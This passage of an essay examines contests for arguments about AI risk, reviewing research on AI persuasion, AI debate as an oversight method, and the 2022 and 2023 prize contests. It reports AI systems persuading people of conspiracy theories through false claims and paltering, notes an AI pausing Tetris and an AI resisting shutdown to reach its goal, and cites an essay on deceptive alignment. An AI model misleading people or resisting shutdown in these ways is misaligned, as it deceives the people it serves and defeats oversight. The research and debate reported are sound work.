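The size of the effect among contest entrants is hard to guess because they differ from debaters. They chose their side, and many already believed it, so their beliefs had less room to change. The time they put in also varied enormously. The prize may also affect how far entrants convince themselves. In a laboratory experiment that two of the same researchers describe in *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), people became more confident of their score on an intelligence test when they learned they could earn money by persuading others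 that they had done well. Greater confidence then made them more persuasive. At the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side also got higher marks. If contest judges react as the debate judges did, they will tend to favour entrants who have convinced themselves.

Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the effect to debaters putting more work into finding arguments for their own side, then not allowing for this when they judged the facts. An entrant who has spent a week collecting reasons to fear AI is in the same position. Those reasons come to mind easily because the entrant went looking for them, without a similar search for reasons on the other side.

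### Does the truth have an advantage?

Mistaken persuaders would do less harm if audiences accepted true conclusions more easily than false ones. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which gives some hope that audiences do. But the AI argued only against the theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether it persuaded people because it was right or because it argued well.

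The three researchers and several others have since had AI argue both for and against conspiracy theories. In the four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and nearly all the theories were false. The researchers randomly assigned an AI system to argue for or against the theory. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

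The truth did have some advantages. Very large shifts in belief, of 40 points or more, occurred in 16% of those who heard the case against a theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. People who had come to believe a theory were also reluctant to spread it. After the AI corrected its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

The most useful result for contests came when the researchers told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Without that instruction, it was about equally good at arguing for and against.

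| | No truth rule | Truth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when the AI argued against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 23% | 6% |

The rule reduced the persuasive effect of the side that was usually wrong by more than half, and had almost no effect on the other side's. In Scott Alexander's terms, the rule is asymmetric. The drop was partly because the AI now failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. But even when it argued for the theory, it was only about two-thirds as persuasive as before.

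The remaining effect came largely from true statements. The AI chose suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering and point out that fact checkers can't flag accurate claims. The Rutherford quotation in the 2022 competition could mislead people in the same way.

So the 2022 rule against misleading arguments was worth having, and if AI risk is real, it should have excluded few good entries. It was probably less effective than the rule in this experiment. So much is known about the Moon landings and the attacks of 11 September 2001 that anyone arguing honestly for a false claim about them soon meets facts that contradict it. Someone who is wrong about future AI, in either direction, can argue for much longer without saying anything false.

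### Two advocates instead of one

In all these experiments, the listener heard from one persuader at a time. Research on "debate", a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, shows the effect of having a second persuader answer the first.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI systems read a science-fiction story and argued about a question on it in front of a judge, who had not read the story and had to choose between two answers. In a debate, two copies of the same model defended different answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after a debate.

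The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mostly by generating several candidate arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Nearly the same method had made political chatbots less accurate. Here it made AI judges less accurate when they heard a single advocate, but more accurate when they heard two opposed advocates. In debates, the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more, whereas a lone advocate gained more when it was wrong. The researchers suspected that the models' ordinary training had already made them good at defending correct answers, leaving more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

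This is the best evidence that rewarding persuasion need not work against the truth, but it depends on judges being able to see which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues warned that without this check, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right.

Their models are now old, and later results have been less uniform. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views on claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard only one advocate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known topics in science and technology and gave the debaters no hidden text to quote from. Human judges improved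 from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, where chance was 50%, and did not improve with one advocate. Results for AI judges were mixed, and in most settings debate didn't help them as it helped people.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for some of the failures. On code and logic problems, debate helped an AI judge only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked each criticism instead of taking it on trust. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. A format in which the two sides work together to resolve their disagreement may suit some audiences better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this format helped the weakest AI judges more than debate did, though stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

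### Opponents, fact checks and audiences

Comparing two of the debate experiments helps separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of checking. The percentages are for human judges.

| | One advocate | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges can see which quotations are genuine (Khan and colleagues) | 78% correct | 88% correct |
| Judges have no such check (Carro and colleagues) | 49% correct, from 51% before | 58% correct, from 41% before |

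The rows come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of checking, but an opponent helped in both. Even when a lone advocate's quotations were genuine, AI judges did worse as the advocate became more persuasive. Under the truth rule in the conspiracy experiments, a lone advocate also kept more than a third of its power to mislead. An opponent can supply true statements that the advocate left out, whereas checking only catches false ones.

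However, an opponent doesn't help much if the audience can't tell whether an objection is good. A machine-learning researcher who reads that an AI paused a game of Tetris, and then that developers easily fix such faults, can judge how well the reply answers the point. A minister reading the same exchange may see only that two experts disagree.

The 2022 competition had a fact check but no opponent to argue against the entries. Anyone could reply under an entry, and some people did, but the spreadsheet of winning arguments did not include the replies. The sceptical characters in *Writing Doom* are not quite the same as an opponent, because Suzy Shepherd wrote both sides and her sceptics could raise only the objections she had thought of or come across. The two people who reviewed her script came closer to being opponents.

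The debate experiments also used questions with known answers. In the early AI Impacts poll, people who saw counterarguments under an argument for AI risk mostly lowered their estimates. If debate works on AI risk as it did on questions about stories and vaccines, some of them were correcting a mistake. They may instead have given too much weight to the last thing they read. Nobody can tell which happened, because the right answer on AI risk isn't known.

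## How could a contest reward sound argument as well as reach?

Contest organisers can reward qualities that tend to go with soundness, such as holding up against an opponent or leaving readers able to explain the reasoning, even without a known answer to check entries against. Commenters on the 2022 LessWrong announcement suggested several ways to do this.

### Paying for both sides

One commenter wanted to keep the prize pool at $20,000 but give half of it to compelling arguments against concern about AI risk. An entry that just told people to work on the harms AI already causes would not win. An entry might win by arguing that work on the problem is less valuable now because more capable AI could later help people think about it.

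One of the moderators who had agreed to take the post off the front page also favoured prizes for both sides. The moderator thought sceptics might even find the result more convincing, because the organisers could show them the best objections the prizes had attracted.

Whether prizes for objections would reward sound argument depends on who writes the objections. Suppose each side had a $10,000 prize pool, and 720 of 800 entries argued for concern about AI risk while 80 argued against it. Entries against would earn $125 on average and entries for would earn about $14, so people who worried about AI would have a financial reason to write as sceptics. Many would do it badly, and real sceptics who saw feeble objections among the winners might think the organisers had rigged the contest. Organisers could ask known sceptics whether they would make the winning objections themselves. This is a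 form of Intellectual Turing Test, which checks whether someone can state a view as convincingly as the people who hold it.

Another commenter called the proposal "a really bad idea". They did not object to red teaming, which means looking for weaknesses in one's own position, but worried that polished rhetoric for the other side might cancel out everything the contest achieved. This objection is strongest for one-liners, because a slogan that makes AI risk sound ridiculous teaches readers nothing, while a paragraph that gives reasons lets them compare arguments.

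Effective altruists ran a red-teaming contest the same year, offering $100,000 or more for criticism of their movement. According to *Announcing a contest*, judges would ask how far a piece had changed their minds about something important. Anyone who pointed out a winning piece whose author had not entered would get 5% of the award, which is a cheap way to find critics who don't read the forums.

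An organiser of the arguments competition, speaking personally, replied that good discussion doesn't require equal treatment of both sides, particularly when most of the community leans one way. The organiser worried more about misleading arguments going unchallenged, and expected the vetting to deal with them. A fair discussion can give more room to the better-supported side, but people join these forums partly because they already worry about AI, so the balance of opinion there is weak evidence of which side is better supported.

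A different organiser was open to accepting arguments for or against concern about AI risk, with no quota, so that the mix of entries would reflect what the community thought. This would cost nothing extra. But if nine in ten entrants were worried and both groups wrote equally well, the 80 or so winners would include about 72 arguments for concern and 8 against, whether or not the concern was justified. Sceptics might also stay away because they expected judges who wanted outreach material to prefer other entries. The organiser promised to discuss the idea with the group, but the brief in *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition* stayed one-sided.

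### A funder that paid for challenges to its own views

That September the FTX Future Fund announced much larger prizes for arguments in either direction. Nick Beckstead's announcement listed the beliefs behind the fund's spending on AI. One was that if developers build AGI by 2070, there is a 15% chance that humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential because it loses control of AGI. Anyone whose published analysis moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000. Moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

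The fund itself would decide whether it had changed its mind, and admitting that its estimate had moved to 7% could cost it half a million dollars. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions on a cause would admit to a mistake. The fund therefore planned an independent jury of superforecasters, who could recommend prizes of $200,000 or more for entries that the fund had wrongly passed over. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay.

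Open Philanthropy (2022) then promised a contest of its own, partly so that people's unfinished entries would not go to waste. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) set out the terms the following March. Six essays would share $225,000. Each had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that people would lose control of it with catastrophic results. The foundation received 135 entries, so the prize money came to about $1,670 per entry, compared with about $25 in the 2022 competition.

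Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) gave 67% of the marks for changing a judge's beliefs and 33% for clarifying the concepts involved. This was also a persuasion contest, but entrants could argue in either direction, and the judges knew the subject and would waste their own grants if they believed a bad argument. The foundation also kept the judges' names secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to one judge's known opinions.

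The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the foundation's staff held strong and unusual views about AI, and asked for a broader panel. He later said that the funder of a scientific prize usually supplies at most one or two judges, and outside experts make up the rest. Schukraft replied that he also worried about groupthink, and that the panel might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But he said the contest aimed to update the foundation's own thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. Thorstad answered that the arguments the foundation finds compelling may not be the ones that really are. Schukraft's defence is reasonable for a contest meant to inform its funder, but it doesn't support using in-house judges when the work is for the public.

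### A list of sceptical winners

All six winning essays were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges were. Quintin Pope won one of the two $50,000 prizes for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and David Wheaton won $37,500 for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*.

Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays. They liked some essays for arguing crisply for conclusions the judges rejected, because the crispness made the arguments easier for others to engage with. Under the official weights, an essay that changed nobody's beliefs could score at most 3.3 out of 10, so these essays probably changed some beliefs. A judge whose estimate starts at 20% may read a good case for 1%, move to 15%, and still think the author is wrong.

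Some readers took the list differently. Chris Leong commented that the foundation now seemed likely to be less worried, and asked by how much. Another commenter was upset that the foundation appeared to be backing away from the problem just as it became most urgent, and wanted a clear statement at the top of the announcement. Schukraft replied that the staff had no single view and that the essays together had not changed the judges' views "a ton". He wrote that the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical, because the contest was looking for the best challenges to the foundation's worldview.

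This is a good answer, and it means that the six essays are filtered evidence, like the winning arguments of 2022. The 2022 rules excluded one side, while the 2023 rules admitted both but favoured whatever would surprise the judges. Open Philanthropy had already published a lot of work on why AI might be dangerous, so another essay arguing this was less likely to change anything. Counting the winners on each side would tell you what the judges had not already taken into account, but very little about how dangerous AI is.

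Another reader asked which essays had changed a judge's mind, and how, but apparently got no answer. Since belief change counted for two-thirds of the marks, the foundation could have published the judges' anonymized probabilities from before and after they read each finalist.

### Paying for replies

A commenter in the 2022 thread thought it would be better to spend part of the prize pool on refuting the posted arguments, because the point was to produce truth, not to be fair to both sides. Defenders replied that the contest was for spreading a truth, but organisers still need refutations to help them find out which arguments are sound.

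The organisers could offer a prize for replies by publishing the 80 provisional winners and allowing two weeks for criticism. For each entry, they would pay $50 for the best reply that finds a real fault, and the entrant would have to fix the fault or give up the prize. This would cost at most $4,000, a fifth of the 2022 prize fund, and would take up some of the judges' time. Two friends could cheat by having one submit a flawed entry for the other to refute, though the entry would first have to get past the volunteers. A more likely problem is that critics would look for trivial slips or write clever but misleading replies, so judges would have to examine each reply as carefully as the entry.

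The comments on the 2023 results show what such a prize might have attracted. In the other $50,000 essay, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued from interest rates. People who expect to be either much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise if investors expect AGI. Rates had not risen accordingly, and the essay concluded that either the markets were wrong or AGI was not close.

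Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had already published a rebuttal and still stood by it. He hadn't thought to enter it in the contest, and regretted that when the essay won. Another commenter thought a rebuttal should have won, since it would correct people who didn't know how little interest rates reveal about AI. Ted Sanders, who had also entered an essay, thought "refuted" was too strong because investors lose money when they are wrong, so their opinion is some evidence. Matthew Barnett argued that if news of AGI made people expect longer lives, they might save more, and rates could fall.

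Barnett's point is the most serious challenge to the essay, because if it is right, the markets' expectations might not show up in interest rates at all. The judges may have considered it, but readers can't tell. Nobody had asked for rebuttals, so much of this discussion took place after the foundation had awarded the money.

A philosophy contest has come closer to paying for replies. *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* invited essays against a particular argument, with marks for anticipating obvious rebuttals. It offered up to another $2,000 for the best comments during a week of discussion.

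### Testing what readers understood

John Wentworth suggested rewarding fast, memorable communication instead of persuasion, and a commenter asked how judges would grade it. Persuasion seemed easy to grade, since organisers could show people an argument and measure how much their concern rose on a five-point scale. Another commenter proposed a multiple-choice Intellectual Turing Test, in which people read an explanation and then try to answer as someone worried about AI would.

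One question might be how a worried researcher would reply to "We can just switch it off." The options could be that the machine would hate its makers, that it would be conscious and have rights, that it could not reach its goal once switched off, or that too many businesses would depend on it. The third is the usual reply, and readers can choose it even if they think it is wrong, which makes the test suitable for explanations.

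The commenter also argued that such communication would persuade people if and only if the ideas behind the concern were correct. But a clear account of a false theory can convince people who don't know the facts against it, and a reader who understands a bad argument can still pass the test. A fairer test would include questions about what a well-informed sceptic would say, so that an explainer would lose marks for leaving out the objections.

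Entrants could game the quiz by writing a list of likely answers for readers to memorise, so organisers would need to keep the questions secret and include objections that the explainer had not mentioned. They would also need about 390 readers per piece to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 50% pass rate and a 60% one. Ten finalists would require 3,900 readers, which would cost about $6,100 at the $1.57 per person that Noah Wilson paid for his survey. Readers of long pieces would expect to be paid more.

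The commenter who proposed the test also pointed out that people might give up before they understood anything. If 30 of 100 people finish a long explainer and 21 of those pass, the pass rate is 70% among finishers but 21% among everyone who started. Organisers should therefore test everyone they recruit, including those who stop early. The commenter suggested judging short arguments by whether they persuade people to look into the subject further, reasoning that the worst result would be some wasted time. But a short argument could still mislead the many people who never look any further.

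### Two entries and six rules

The scoring rule can decide the winner even when everyone agrees on the measurements. In an invented example, organisers test two entries on similar groups of readers, and 40% of people pass the comprehension quiz without reading either entry. Entry A raises concern by 0.8 on a five-point scale but leaves the pass rate at 40%. Entry B raises concern by only 0.3 but lifts the pass rate to 70%.

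To combine the two measures, the organisers have to put them on one scale. If they count a one-point rise in concern as 100, A gets 80 for concern and B gets 30. If they count a two-point rise as 100, A gets 40 and B gets 15.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern only | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
| Comprehension only | 40 | 70 | B |
| Equal weights, one point of concern = 100 | 60 | 50 | A |
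| Equal weights, two points of concern = 100 | 40 | 42.5 | B |
| 67% concern and 33% comprehension, one point = 100 | 66.8 | 43.2 | A |
| At least 60% comprehension, then most concern | Out | 0.3 | B |

If one point of concern is worth 100 and *w* is the weight on concern, A's total is 80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) and B's is 30*w* + 70(1 − *w*). The totals are equal when *w* is 0.375, and A wins when *w* is higher. With equal weights, A wins on one scale and B wins on the other, so organisers would have to publish both the scale and the weights before they see the results.

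None of these rules measures accuracy. Suppose fact checkers find that 50% of A's factual claims and 90% of B's are correct. If one point of concern counts as 100, the average of the three scores is about 57 for A and 63 for B. But if A's author then adds a frightening image that increases the rise in concern from 0.8 to 1.1 points, A wins with an average of 67, even though its author hasn't corrected any errors.

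A minimum standard prevents this. If entries need 80% accuracy to qualify, no amount of concern can make up for A's false claims, and its author has to fix them. But B's author would have no reason to correct the last 10%, and a percentage counts a wrong date the same as a mistake that undermines the conclusion. A better rule would disqualify any entry with an uncorrected error that its conclusion depends on, then give the rest a weighted score that still includes accuracy.

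In 2023, Open Philanthropy screened essays against minimum requirements, then gave those that passed a weighted score. The first round removed essays that were under 500 words, copied, written by AI, off topic or out of touch with the academic literature. This round tested good faith more than accuracy. The rules also required all information in an entry to be "true, accurate, and correct in all respects", but nobody could apply that literally to a forecast for 2043.

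### Judges, corrections, delays and labels

Organisers have tried only some of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Prizes open to both sides | Open Philanthropy awarded them in 2023 |
| Prizes for replies | The cluelessness contest offered some for comments |
| Comprehension scoring | A proposal from 2022, with no known use in a contest on AI risk |
| Independent or sceptical judges | The Future Fund planned a jury but collapsed first |
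| Sources for factual claims | The 2022 competition required them |
| Corrections published beside the winners | No known use, though readers post criticism in comments |
| Payment after audience tests | No known use |
| A label saying that a text won a one-sided contest | No known use |

The organisers could ask a machine-learning researcher who doubts the risk to mark false claims and missing steps in the entries. This sceptic wouldn't need a vote on whether AI is dangerous, and a second judge would confirm each mark so that the sceptic couldn't reject everything. The Future Fund's jury might have done some of this, since the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament were far less worried about AI than the specialists. The Future of Life Institute used mostly outside judges in 2024, but it chose them for their knowledge of AI risk or communication, not for their doubts. The choice of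 judges also affects how outsiders see a contest. When a contest on technical problems in alignment chose a panel without a senior machine-learning researcher, a commenter warned that people in that field would conclude no such researcher took the ideas seriously.

Corrections matter because readers treat a prize as a recommendation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought several of the 2023 winners were weak, feared that people would add them to reading lists on the foundation's authority. One was *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, which won $25,000. It broke the path to catastrophe into steps and combined many people's estimates for each. Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, commented that its main mistake was treating the estimates for different steps as independent.

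Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and half the people surveyed give each step a 90% chance while the other half give each 10%. Their own overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If a model pairs each person's answer about one step with a random person's answer about the other, the average falls to 25%. The model makes catastrophe look less likely because it ignores that the people who worry about one step also worry about the other.

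Sevilla's objection appears in the comments on the forum, but not on the foundation's own list of winners. Schukraft mentioned on that list that Michael Cohen had written an updated version of his winning essay, so it could easily have included a line about serious criticisms too. Mowshowitz complained that readers couldn't tell which points in the essays the judges had found useful and which they had rejected. A short explanation of each award would help, and would take little extra work because the judges have already read the essays.

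The Center for AI Safety could have tied the 2022 prizes to its planned audience tests by paying half of each prize when it chose the winners and the rest a month later, after testing what readers remembered. The test would have to measure comprehension as well as concern, or it would give entrants more reason to frighten readers. Waiting is harder for entrants who have spent their own savings, as Suzy Shepherd did on *Writing Doom*. The funder also may not last, as happened with the Future Fund, so organisers who delay payment should first deposit the money with a third party.

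Labels saying how an argument was selected would cost almost nothing. One for the 2022 collection might read "Chosen from over 800 entries in a contest for arguments that AI is dangerous." At 14 words, this is more than half the length allowed for a one-liner, so speakers would be unlikely to recite it after a slogan. It would work better in a film's credits, on a web page or at the foot of a briefing, where a minister's staff could see that somebody had selected the argument and look for the other side's case before repeating the argument.
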